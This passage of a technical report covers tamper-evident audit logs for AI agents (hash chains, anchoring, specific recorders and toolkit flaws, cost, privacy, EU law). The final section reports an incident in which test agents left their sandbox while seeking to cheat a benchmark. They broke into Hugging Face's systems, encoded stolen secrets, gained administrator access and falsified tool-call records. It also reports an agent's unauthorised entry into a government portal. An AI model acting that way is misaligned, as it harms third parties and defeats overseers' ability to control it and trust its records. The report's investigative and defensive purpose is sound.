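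Anchoring means storing a root or the latest hash where the log's operator can't change it. It detects an operator who rebuilds the whole log with the real signing key. It can also detect a fork, in which the operator keeps two versions of the log. For example, the company could show the payment provider a version in which a supervisor approved the refund, and show the customer one in which nobody did. Both versions would pass every internal check, but at most one would match the anchored root.

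A company can test its verifier by making these changes to a copy of its log. In the first four rows, the person making the change doesn't have the signing key.

| Change | Hash chain | Chain and signatures | Chain, signatures and anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the first entry only | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Edit the last entry | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Edit the first entry and recompute all later hashes | Missed | Caught | Caught |
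| Delete the last ten entries | Missed | Missed | Caught if already anchored |
| Rebuild the log with the signing key | Missed | Missed | Caught for anchored entries |
| Show two people different logs | Missed | Missed | Caught if both check the same anchor |

### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine a hash chain, Merkle trees and anchoring on a public blockchain. Their prototype, about 1,500 lines of Python, intercepts an agent's tool calls and records eight fields for each:

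| Field | What it would hold for order 4471 |
|---|---|
| Intent | The proposed call: `issue_refund`, order 4471, $180 |
| Policy evaluation | The rule on refunds over $100, its version and its verdict |
| Human approval | The supervisor, the time and the prompt the supervisor saw |
| Execution | The exact request sent to the payment provider |
| Effects | The provider's reply |
| Context provenance | Hashes of the complaint and other material the agent read, and whether this was a test or live system |
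| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent's program and its tools |
| Delegation provenance | The orchestrator's identity, the hash of its own log entry, and the authority it passed on |

The intent field holds only the proposed action. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's reasoning because its form varies between models, it raises privacy and ownership problems, and some providers may forbid customers to log it. An investigator can compare the intent with the execution to see whether a proposed $180 became $1,800 on the way to the provider. But a single event holds both the intent and the effects, so the recorder can complete it only after the action. The payments server would still need to store a separate intent record before the action.

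The recorder encrypts the full contents of each event and stores them separately from the hash chain. For each event, the chain holds a short record with the event's ID, its position, the hash of its contents, the previous record's hash, and a few readable details such as the tool's name and the time.

The recorder groups events into epochs, by default 100 events each. At the end of epoch *t* it computes the Merkle root *M*ₜ and then the epoch root:

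*R*ₜ = *H*(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁)

Here *H* is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. The first epoch uses 32 zero bytes in place of a previous root. If someone deletes all of epoch 6, the root of epoch 7 no longer follows from the root before it. The blockchain stores only each epoch's root and a reference to the previous one, so outsiders can't read anything about the refunds there.

The encryption lets the company reveal some events and not others. A master secret produces a key for each epoch, and the epoch key produces a key for each event:

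*K*ₜ = HKDF(*master*, *epoch ID*)
*k*ₜ,ᵢ = HKDF(*K*ₜ, *event ID*)

HKDF is a standard function for deriving one key from another, and it can't be reversed. An auditor investigating three refunds out of a thousand receives three event keys, decrypts those events, and checks them against the anchored root. Limiting access this way works only while the audit is cooperative. If a court orders the company to hand over an epoch key, the recipient can read every event in that epoch.

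#### What the recorder doesn't protect

In Bindschaedler and colleagues' threat model, an attacker takes over the agent's machine and then tries to edit, delete or reorder log entries, or to fork the log. They state that they can't guarantee the truth of anything the machine writes after the takeover. They also require at least one of three conditions to hold: the anchored roots stay available and unchanged, the verifier's keys and any outside monitors stay safe, or a copy of the log exists on another machine. In practice a company needs the copy in any case, because lost entries can't be recovered from a root.

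The recorder is explicitly not meant to guarantee a complete log. Its hashes will not reveal a refund that bypasses it or an event that someone suppresses before its epoch closes. The paper suggests running the gateway in protected hardware that can prove to outsiders which code it runs. This would make a bypass harder, but nobody has built it into the recorder yet.

#### Speed, storage and price

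The paper reports that the full system adds about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. Its measurements show that both numbers are totals, including the work of ordinary logging:

| Setup | Median time per event | 99% of events finish within | Bytes per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON log | 20.3 µs | 31 µs | 272 |
| Eight-field events in a compact binary format | 6.0 µs | 10 µs | 476 |
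| With a hash chain | 48.2 µs | 77 µs | 477 |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 |
| With signed anchors | 47.6 µs | 30 ms | 512 |

The protection adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event compared with a plain log. The long delays come from the one event in a hundred that closes an epoch, and a live system could close epochs in the background. On 38 events from real runs of a coding agent, the protection added about 14 microseconds. These times look too short to include waiting for a disk to confirm each write, so durable intent records would probably take longer.

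Anchoring 100,000 events would cost a projected $6,885 on Ethereum, or $2.30 on a layer-2 network, a cheaper system that settles its transactions on Ethereum. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation on a test network but assumed the fees and the currency's price, so the real cost will vary. Smaller epochs cost more but leave less time for undetected changes. At one event per second, epochs of ten events cost $22.95 and leave a ten-second gap, while epochs of 1,000 cost 23 cents and leave a gap of about 17 minutes.

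With 300 refunds an hour and three entries for each, the refund company would fill a 100-event epoch in just under seven minutes, but filling one might take hours on a quiet night. The company should therefore close an epoch after a fixed time even if it isn't full.

#### Tamper detection and search

The researchers tampered with a synthetic log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The hash chain caught nine of ten edits, nine of ten deletions and every reordering, but missed changes to the final event. Adding Merkle trees detected those changes too, and anchoring also caught all ten forks. There were no false alarms.

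The simulated attack was fairly crude, though. An attacker who recomputed the later hashes would have escaped detection by the chain at all ten positions, and one who could also replace the stored Merkle roots would have escaped that layer too, leaving only the anchor to reveal the change. The perfect scores show that the code works as designed, but they don't estimate how often it would catch a real intruder.

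The search results have little to do with tamper evidence, since an ordinary database with the same fields would presumably do as well. In one planted incident, a text search for policy checks returned 79 events, of which one was relevant (a precision of 0.013). A search for the relevant delegation returned 13 events, of which one was correct (0.077). Queries on the structured fields returned only the right events (1.0). The researchers also wrote the queries and planted the incidents themselves, and they compared their system with a plain text log rather than a mature audit product.

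### Choosing an anchor by whom to trust

Every kind of anchor replaces trust in the log's operator with trust in somebody else.

| Anchor | Whom one must trust | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Whoever runs the storage and controls its retention settings | An administrator with enough power removes the lock or closes the account |
| Transparency log, a shared append-only log built on a Merkle tree | The log's operator, unless independent parties check it | The operator shows different versions to different readers |
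| Timestamping authority, which signs a hash together with the time | The authority's key and clock | The company gets timestamps for two versions and later shows only one |
| Public blockchain | The network, to keep running and not reverse confirmed entries | The company anchors a second version from another account |

Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a hash chain with write-once storage for internal audits. For two companies that already work together, they accept that a transparency log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler. They reserve the blockchain for parties who never agreed on a neutral third party and describe it as the only option in their comparison that needs no such agreement.

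The paper's comparison slightly overstates the blockchain's advantage. The parties still have to know which blockchain account belongs to the company's recorder. Otherwise the company could anchor two logs from two accounts and later present whichever suits it. In the paper's design, each recorder publishes its account in advance, for example in a signed statement, and the earlier of two conflicting anchors from one account counts as the valid one. The parties also need to arrange access to the log entries, because the blockchain holds only hashes. If they have to settle all this beforehand, they could name a timestamping authority in the same contract. The comparison is also purely analytical, because the paper's experiments didn't include any of the other anchors.

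AWS signs files of hashes that let customers check whether their CloudTrail logs have changed. Customers have to trust AWS, which is often acceptable when the dispute is between two of them. But Seyedkazemi Ardebili notes that the signatures cover calls to AWS services and not an agent's prompts and answers. The refund on order 4471 would also be missing from the logs if the payment provider is outside AWS. Seyedkazemi Ardebili also examined the documentation of eleven agent-tracing tools in June 2026 and found none that made stored traces tamper-evident.

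### halo-record and the missing Tuesday

A company can prove little with a hash chain that it alone holds, as the open-source Python package *halo-record* shows. The package writes each of an agent's actions to a hash-chained file, which a customer can verify without a key or an account. Its documentation promises an audit trail that "the vendor runs but cannot edit", but the same page says the vendor can delete a bad day's records and rebuild the chain. Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an August 2026 report that includes an interview with the package's developer, Brian Kuan, describes the same scenario.

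Suppose the log has 500 entries on Monday night and 620 on Tuesday night. On Wednesday the vendor removes 20 embarrassing entries from Tuesday and recomputes the hashes. The new file has 600 entries, and every link in its hash chain is valid.

A witness outside the vendor's control can expose a rebuilt log. It regularly stores the number of entries and the latest hash, without seeing what the entries contain. Suppose it stored "620" and the hash of entry 620 on Tuesday night, and the vendor later removed 20 of those entries and rebuilt the log. The rebuilt log can't match, because adding 20 harmless entries would restore the count but not the hash. As the log grows, a verifier can use the stored count to find which entry to check.

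The vendor can run its own witness, which may reassure its engineers, but customers have no reason to trust it. Kuan plans to fund the project by running a hosted witness. Kuan told Help Net Security that vendors adopt the package because it helps them close deals, and that most users so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out.

The package calls the result of this check a completeness verdict, which could mislead people. A witness can show that the entries present at its last visit are still there. The check also passes if the vendor deletes the 20 entries on Tuesday afternoon, before the witness stores anything, or never writes them. If the witness visited every minute instead of every night, the vendor would have less time to delete entries unnoticed, but it could still leave them out of the log.

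Independent witnesses can also make it much harder for a transparency log's operator to show a customer one history and the payment provider another. In an IETF draft on agent records, witnesses verify that each new root is consistent with the log's earlier ones, countersign it, and publish the countersignature where the operator can't remove it.

### Gaps in the Agent Audit Trail draft

Sharif's draft starts a new hash chain for every session. This suits a system that handles many cases at once, but no chain connects one case to the next. The company could delete every record of case 88017, and all the other sessions would still pass verification. The draft recommends storing a final hash of each session in a separate append-only system. This is worth requiring because it would expose the deletion.

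The draft handles deliberate deletions, for example of personal data, by replacing the record with a "tombstone" that keeps its ID and its link to the previous record. The tombstone has different contents, so its hash doesn't match the one stored in the next record. It therefore also contains the original record's hash, which verifiers may accept instead. The draft's verification steps omit this exception, so a program that follows them literally would report a lawful deletion as tampering.

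If a program does allow the exception, an intruder could replace the record of a stolen refund with a tombstone and copy the old hash into it. The draft keeps the original signature, but that signature can't verify the new contents. It would be safer if whoever authorised the deletion signed the tombstone and the company kept a separate list of approved deletions.

The draft also allows a record to carry a token from a timestamping authority, which prevents the company from writing a record in March and passing it off as one from December. Several competing drafts propose similar formats. IETF's *Agent Action Receipts* (2026) lists some of them and acknowledges that chaining and signing such records is not new. A company that adopts one of these formats now may have to convert its logs later.

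### Storage faults in Microsoft's toolkit

Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes the Agent Governance Toolkit's audit logs as append-only and hash-chained. But in commit 573f989, the version of the code that flyingpenguin reviewed, the Rust port kept the log only in memory, so restarting the program erased it. An intruder could have destroyed the evidence by crashing the program, without forging a hash.

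The port also had an optional limit on the number of entries, which broke the integrity check. If the limit is 1,000, the program deletes entry 1 when entry 1,001 arrives. Entry 2 is now the oldest, and it still contains the hash of entry 1. The verifier requires the oldest entry to have no previous hash, so it reports tampering. It does so from then on, and nobody can tell a real attack from a full buffer. According to flyingpenguin, no production code ran the check, so the fault could have gone unnoticed for a long time.

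A checkpoint would solve this. Before deleting old entries, the program would save them elsewhere, sign the hash of the last one, and give the verifier that hash as its starting point. *libro 0.92.0*, another Rust logging library, similarly archives old entries and links the new chain to the end of the old one.

It is unclear whether Microsoft has fixed the eviction fault. The documentation for its later Rust release, version 4.0.0, lists functions to create a log, add entries, verify the chain and search it, but none to save the log to disk. The Python port handles storage better. Microsoft's tutorial *Audit Logging & Compliance* also creates the log in memory by default, but it tells developers to use durable storage in production and provides a component that writes to a file. That component protects each entry with a keyed hash, and the writer and the verifier share the same secret key.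 Anyone who can check the file can therefore also forge it, so it wouldn't convince the payment provider.

In Microsoft's draft *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, the hash of each entry covers nine fields, but not the approver's identity, the policy version or the separate hash of the action's arguments. Someone could replace `supervisor-118` with another supervisor in the approval field, and the chain would still verify. Microsoft warns verifiers not to rely on those three fields and plans to cover them in the next version.

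In the draft, the toolkit's function for anchoring records outside the system currently only marks them "local", so a commitment record doesn't show that anyone outside holds a copy. The draft also forbids storage code from raising an error when a write fails, so an application that relies only on this interface wouldn't know to hold a refund while the log is down.

flyingpenguin advises sending every entry to external storage as soon as the program writes it, instead of exporting the log later. To check for the eviction fault, a developer can set the limit to ten entries, write eleven, and run the verifier on the untouched log.

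## Cost, privacy and retention

Checks, intent records and anchors add a little delay and storage to every tool call. To estimate how much, suppose a company larger than the one in the refund example makes a million tool calls a day, or about 12 a second.

### A budget for one million calls a day

| Item | Figure per unit | Total per day |
|---|---|---|
| Event records | 512 bytes each | 512 MB |
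| Payloads | 20 KB per call (an assumption) | 20 GB |
| Anchoring on a layer-2 network | $2.30 per 100,000 events | $23 |
| Making the records tamper-evident | 44,600 events a second on one processor core | 22 seconds of processor time |
| Checking each call before it runs | 8.3 ms | 2.3 hours of waiting, spread over all the calls |

The 512 bytes and the anchoring price come from the recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues built. *Proof of Execution* (2026) describes another tamper-evident recorder for agents, with records of a similar size. Eight events took 3.1 KB, or about 390 bytes each, and compressed to 1.1 KB in total. The processor figure is from *AuditWeave* (2026), a logging library. Writing separate intent, decision and outcome entries for every call should triple the storage and the anchoring cost, to about 1.5 GB and $69.

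Payloads are the longer texts behind each event, such as a customer's complaint, a retrieved document or a tool's full response. *Proof of Execution* estimates that they can add one to two orders of magnitude to the size of the event records for an agent with a long context. For this company, that would be roughly 5 to 50 GB a day, and the table uses 20 GB. Over six months, the company would accumulate 3.7 TB of payloads and 94 GB of event records.

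In dollars, anchoring is the largest expense at first, at about $690 a month with epochs of 100 events. Keeping six months of payloads costs about $92 a month if storage costs 2.5 cents per gigabyte per month. But at this volume, epochs of 100 events would close every nine seconds. With epochs of 1,000 events, each epoch still closes within a minute and a half, and anchoring costs only $69 a month, which makes payloads the largest expense. All of these costs are small compared with the cost of the models, which is $10,000 a day for a million calls at one cent each.

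Most of the payload text is repetitive. The system prompt in LogAct's test took up 70 KB, and saving a prompt of that size with every call would add 70 GB of identical text a day. The company can store each version of the prompt once and put its hash in the records. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a guide on a company blog, suggests hashing everything and saving in full whatever would be hardest to reconstruct. That applies especially to retrieved documents and the agent's stored memories, because they differ between runs.

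Nian and colleagues report a median of 8.3 milliseconds for a check by the Aegis gate, which is 0.8% of a model call lasting one second and 0.03% of one lasting 30 seconds. The overhead is proportionally larger for an agent that runs many quick tools between model calls. In *Proof of Execution*, recording added about 2.7 milliseconds to every workload, which was 4% of a batch of 50 parallel calls but 66% of a single call that otherwise took 4.1 milliseconds. If an agent read 200 small files one after another, an 8.3-millisecond check on each would add 1.7 seconds.

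False alarms could cost far more than any of this. Aegis wrongly stopped 1.2% of harmless calls in its developers' test. At that rate, a company with a million harmless calls a day would have 12,000 false alarms to review, which would take 100 hours a day at 30 seconds each. The test used only 500 calls, and the real rate would depend on the company's own traffic. A company can avoid most of this review by recording every call but requiring human approval for only a few kinds.

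### Blocking and batched writes

With a blocking write, the agent waits for confirmation that the log entry has been stored. The program can instead batch its writes, holding entries in memory and storing them together, perhaps once a second. At 12 calls a second, a power failure would erase about 12 entries from a one-second buffer. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026), a design for signing the steps of an agent's work, writes its audit log in the background through a buffer. It reports about 0.2 milliseconds of cryptographic work per operation, not including time spent waiting for a disk.

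*Proof of Execution* instead allows only one component to make lasting changes, and that component must get a sealed acknowledgment from the recorder before each one. Every change therefore has an entry that predates it, as long as no other component holds a credential that can make such changes and nobody has stolen the recorder's signing key. A batched log can't guarantee this, because a crash can destroy an entry and leave the change in place.

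Blocking writes are worth the delay for actions that the company can't easily undo or may have to justify, such as payments, deletions, messages to customers and changes to permissions. Neely (2026) makes a similar distinction in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, accepting a chat log for an agent that drafts a summary or books a meeting but wanting fuller records once an agent spends money, commits the business or advises a customer.

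Bulk exports and reads of sensitive data should also require a blocking write. An agent that summarises a file of medical records doesn't change the file, but if the summary goes to the wrong person, the company can't take the disclosure back.

Log records for order lookups, searches of public documentation and drafts for an employee to review can be written in batches. The main reason is that a blocking write makes every lookup depend on the log, so a log outage that should only delay refunds would also stop employees from finding orders. Batching also saves time, but that is a fairly weak reason given how long the model takes. If many blocking writes arrive together, the log can store them with a single disk operation and confirm them all, using a database technique called group commit.

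### What a thief could find in the log

A complete log of the refund on order 4471 could contain the customer's name and address, the complaint, a photo of the damaged goods, the employee's ID and the system prompt. If a developer logs whole requests, it also contains the access token from the `Authorization` header. Someone who reads the log before the token expires could use it to issue refunds as the refund agent. Short-lived tokens expire within minutes or hours, but an API key or a password that a user pasted into a chat may work for years.

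The log also brings together data that the company otherwise keeps apart. A support employee may be able to open only one customer's order at a time, while anyone who can search the log can read every complaint. The log also shows which refunds go through without approval, which is useful to a thief. Keeping full copies to protect the log from tampering increases these risks, because each copy is another place to steal it from.

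The company should never log working credentials. For a token, logging the ID is enough. For headers and tool arguments, a list of fields to keep is safer than a list of fields to remove, because a developer may add a new secret field and forget to add it to the removal list.

### Four ways to protect the contents

Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a constraint on what evidence an organisation can collect and keep, and the common protections constrain it in different ways:

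| Method | What an investigator can show about order 4471 | What someone who steals the log learns |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction, which removes values before storage | Only what the remaining fields show | Nothing about the removed values |
| Keyed hashes in place of the values | Whether a complaint obtained elsewhere is the one the agent read | Very little without the key |
| Encryption with a key for each record | Everything, if the company releases that record's key | Only the unencrypted details, such as the time and the tool |
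| Restricted access to readable records | Everything | Everything |

Passwords should be redacted, since no investigator needs them. But if the account that received the $180 were redacted, the log could not be used to settle a dispute over where the money went.

In Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder, an auditor without any decryption key can still check an event's encrypted record against the anchored root. This proves that the company committed to that record and hasn't changed it since, but it doesn't reveal the refund amount. The company also has to protect the keys, because it can't read the evidence without them, and a thief could take them along with the log if they are stored together.

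Restricting access keeps the most evidence and is the easiest to set up. Darinor recommends giving the agent's runtime a credential that can only add entries and giving reviewers a separate credential for reading, preferably on different infrastructure. This prevents an intruder who takes over the runtime from reading old entries, but a dishonest administrator, or anyone who finds an unprotected backup, can still read everything.

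A mixture works best for the refund log. The company could store the tool, the amount and the verified identities in readable form under restricted access, encrypt the complaint and the photo, and leave out credentials.

### Hashes of values that are easy to guess

Someone can recover a hashed value without reversing the hash function, by hashing guesses until one matches. Suppose the company replaces each refund amount with its SHA-256 hash, and no refund exceeds $500. A laptop that computes a million hashes a second could try all 50,000 possible amounts in whole cents in a twentieth of a second. Hashing the amount together with a four-digit order number gives 500 million combinations, which would take the same laptop about eight minutes. Phone numbers, dates of birth and employee IDs have the same weakness, but a long random access token has far too many possible values to try.

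A keyed hash mixes in a secret, so someone without the secret can't test guesses. If the company uses one key for the whole log, equal values still produce equal hashes, so both an investigator and a thief can see that the same account received nine refunds. Hashing each record with a different random value, called a salt, hides the repetition as long as the company keeps the salts secret and stores them apart from the log.

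An ordinary hash of a payload's readable text can expose the contents even if the payload itself is encrypted. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder keeps such a hash so that an auditor can check the decrypted contents against it. If a payload held little more than an order number and an amount, a thief could guess both and check the guesses against the hash, without breaking the encryption. Adding a secret random value to each payload before hashing it would prevent this.

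### Erasing data from an append-only log

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can in many cases require an organisation to erase data about them. Exceptions include data the organisation needs for a legal obligation or a legal claim. If the customer who placed order 4471 asks for erasure during a dispute over the refund, the company can probably keep the entry. But it can't keep the entry indefinitely just because deleting it would break the hash chain.

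The European Data Protection Board, or EDPB (2026), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, addressed this conflict in guidelines on blockchains that it adopted in July. According to Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, a law firm's summary, they differ very little from the draft of April 2025. A company's own audit log is an easier case than a blockchain, because the company controls all the copies and can delete them, but much of the reasoning carries over:

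- Technical impossibility is no excuse for failing to comply, so an organisation has to plan for erasure when it designs the system.
- Encrypted personal data is still personal data. Deleting the key makes it unreadable only until someone breaks the encryption, and doesn't help if the key leaked earlier.
- A keyed or salted hash also counts as personal data. Once the organisation deletes the original and the key or salt, nobody should be able to link the hash to the person.
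- Hashes with neither a key nor a salt are generally not enough to protect personal data on a public blockchain.
- The lifetime of the blockchain is not automatically a suitable retention period, and the limits also apply to identifiers, which in the refund log would include `employee-2291`.

The guidelines are not entirely consistent. One passage presents encryption and keyed hashes as ways to put personal data on a blockchain when necessary, but a later one advises against recording it there even in encrypted or hashed form, because it is so difficult to correct or erase. The safest approach for an audit log is to keep personal data in ordinary storage, where the company can delete it, and to anchor only roots. After deletion, the remaining record no longer shows whom it concerned, but a verifier can still use it to check the surrounding entries. For inaccurate data, the EDPB accepts that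 a later entry cancelling the earlier one is sometimes enough.

Deleting encryption keys is difficult in a system that derives them from other keys. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that destroying one event's key achieves nothing if the epoch key can produce it again, so the company has to destroy or replace the epoch key. But anyone with the master secret can recreate a deleted epoch key. Destroying the master secret would make every other event unreadable unless the company first re-encrypted those events under new keys. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that their method satisfies the GDPR.

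A simpler approach would be to create an independent random key for each customer and use it to encrypt the payloads about them. To erase the customer's data, the company deletes that 32-byte key and any backup copies of it. The company must also deal with unencrypted details such as order number 4471, which identifies the customer to anyone who can look it up in the order database.

Erasure also gives a dishonest insider a way to destroy evidence, so the company should require a second person to approve each deletion. It should log who asked for the deletion, who approved it and on what legal ground, without repeating the deleted data. It should also block deletions for any case under investigation.

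The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a wider package. The GDPR proposals were still under negotiation as of July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires logging for "high-risk" systems. These are systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, or safety components of products that Annex I covers. An agent that refunds customers is probably not high-risk.

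| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, which develops the system | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer, which uses the system | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page, the logs must cover events relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring by the provider after sale and by the deployer. The article sets detailed minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

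The six-month retention period is a minimum. The European Commission's *Article 26* page shows that the period must suit the system's purpose and that other laws, especially on data protection, can change it. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires. Since each party only has to keep the logs it controls, an investigator may need to request logs from both the agent's vendor and the company using the agent.

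The AI Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

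None of the three articles explicitly requires a verified identity for each component, or a record of an action before it runs. The closest rule, on biometric systems, concerns the people who check the results. As Bindschaedler and colleagues note, Article 12 doesn't prescribe cryptographic tamper evidence either. A log that copied `X-Agent-ID` from each request and wrote each entry after the action ran could arguably satisfy the wording. Article 12 does require traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and a regulator might object that such a log doesn't provide this for a system of several agents, but that argument would depend on the case.

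Technical standards don't yet fill this gap. OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for traces. Its conventions for recording model calls are settled enough to build on, according to Darinor, but its fields for sessions, agent identity and handoffs between agents are still experimental, and some have changed names between releases. A company can use those fields for debugging, but its audit log should have its own stable names for the actor and the delegation chain.

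### Choosing retention periods

The AI Act sets a minimum retention period for some logs, while the GDPR requires deletion of personal data once the purpose has ended and any legal retention period has expired. For example, the EDPB mentions EU anti-money-laundering rules that require keeping certain identity and transaction data for at least five years after a business relationship ends.

A single retention period is rarely right for the whole log. The EDPB advises setting the period for each piece of data according to its purpose, which also saves storage. Suppose 3% of the million daily calls change something. If the company keeps the payloads of those calls for six months and all other payloads for 30 days, it stores about 0.7 TB, compared with 3.7 TB if it keeps every payload for six months. It can still keep the small event records for the full six months. A provider or deployer of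 a high-risk system should first check whether its payloads count as part of the logs it must keep.

A model provider's records are a poor substitute for the company's own. According to Darinor, OpenAI keeps API data for 30 days by default, and not at all for customers with a zero-retention agreement. In either case, OpenAI would have no record left if a customer disputed a refund after six weeks. Terms differ between providers and contracts, so the company should check its own terms before relying on a provider's records.

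Old entries also have to remain readable. Darinor recommends recording the versions of the log format, harness and model in every entry. Without the format version, an investigator who opens a December entry in June may not know whether `amount` meant dollars or cents.

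## Reconstructing an incident when the logs are incomplete

Investigators rarely get a complete log with verified identities and intent records, so they usually have to work out who acted from whatever records survive. The best-documented case is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability. Hugging Face could soon describe much of what the agents had done, but it didn't know whose they were, and OpenAI didn't know they were its own until a week after the intrusion ended.

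### How OpenAI learned that the agents were its own

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to exploit flaws in software. They left OpenAI's isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's production systems while looking for ways to cheat.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to odd activity by ExploitGym agents inside its research network. They let the test continue |
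| 5 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to a compromised internal server, which it takes offline and rebuilds |
| 9 July, 02:28 | First agent action that Hugging Face later recovered |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A further alert starts a new investigation at OpenAI |
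| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI links the intrusion to its agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system but didn't know which model powered it. It described more than 17,000 recorded events as the full log of the attacker's actions. Its later timeline, which Schneier quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers only the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face could recover, spread over about four and a half days. These came from "some of the agent logs" on an outside code sandbox that the agents had used, which Hugging Face matched with its own platform logs, so the true number of actions is probably higher.

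According to OpenAI's technical report, three records connected the two investigations on 20 July:

- OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files they had preserved from an account on an outside storage service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response.
- The hostname of OpenAI's internal package server, from which agents could install software, had turned up in Hugging Face's investigation.
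- The same outside storage account had turned up there too.

The matching credentials alone would have been fairly weak evidence, because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials and the storage account login exposed on the public internet, where another intruder could also have found them. The hostname points more directly to OpenAI, though an intruder could have planted it. An unrelated intruder is very unlikely to have matched on all three.

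According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the match came about when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already done so because of the attack. OpenAI (2026) published its disclosure the next day.

### From the company to individual agents

The three records identified OpenAI, but not which of its agents took each action. Until early July, many workloads in OpenAI's research environment shared one credential for the package server, so the credential couldn't distinguish between agents.

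Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating an attack by AI agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs and more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board the agents had improvised. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

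The agents signed their messages with names they made up. One called itself PHASEONE10841, and a later agent with the same task took a similar name. The researchers at first thought "PHASEONE" referred to a phase of a project, and discovered the mistake only on their third visit. To check their transcripts' coverage, they drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They estimate from this sample that agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

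Their evidence still had gaps:

- Many transcripts lacked short stretches, partly because the agents' containers had been reset. The collection held a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.
- The transcripts had no times for individual actions. The researchers reconstructed them and checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.
- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the cluster that ran it. The researchers think it unlikely that agents altered the messages, but can't rule it out.
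- At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified tool calls. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST", because the agent had arranged for a different command to run.

The falsified calls that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but the researchers acknowledge that better falsifications would have been harder to find. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts, unless the monitors read a different copy or the statement covers only training runs.

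### Missing logs, unread logs and late notice

A long delay before anyone names the responsible agent can have several causes, and better logging fixes only some of them.

Hugging Face's records were incomplete because the agents had run their commands from a sandbox that neither company owned. Hugging Face obtained part of the sandbox's logs only while it was stopping the intrusion, and some of the evidence was unreadable at first because the agents had encoded it. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary on a technology company's site, reports that a simple scan of the logs recovered only 25% of the secrets the agents had taken. Hugging Face found the rest after it worked out the encoding.

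OpenAI's responders, by contrast, knew roughly who was acting, because they had traced the activity behind the 27 June alert to an ExploitGym test, but they didn't see how serious it was. After the 5 July alert they found an unauthorised administrator-level user, and cyber tests resumed two days later. OpenAI acknowledges that the people in charge of incident response didn't grasp the significance of the agents' messages to one another. It also says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate with hindsight, but it suggests that the evidence was available.

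Attribution came 11 days after the first recovered action. None of that delay was due to late disclosure, because OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it made the connection.

In another case, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency, on 18 June 2026. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, while reviewing misaligned behaviour by its models, and notified the agency 30 days after that, on 10 September. OpenAI sent the notice to a public mailbox for vulnerability reports, and Services Australia informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, five days later.

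OpenAI found the June access in August, so it presumably had the records all along. A complete log would not have shortened the last 30 days. In mid-September the company published a framework for reporting such behaviour, along with six cases. The Indian Express' *An OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website. Why does it matter?* points out that the Australian case was not among them.

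The government also did not detect the access on its own. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an official investigation will examine why. The portal would need more logging if it kept no record of the access, and better alerts if it kept one that nobody examined.

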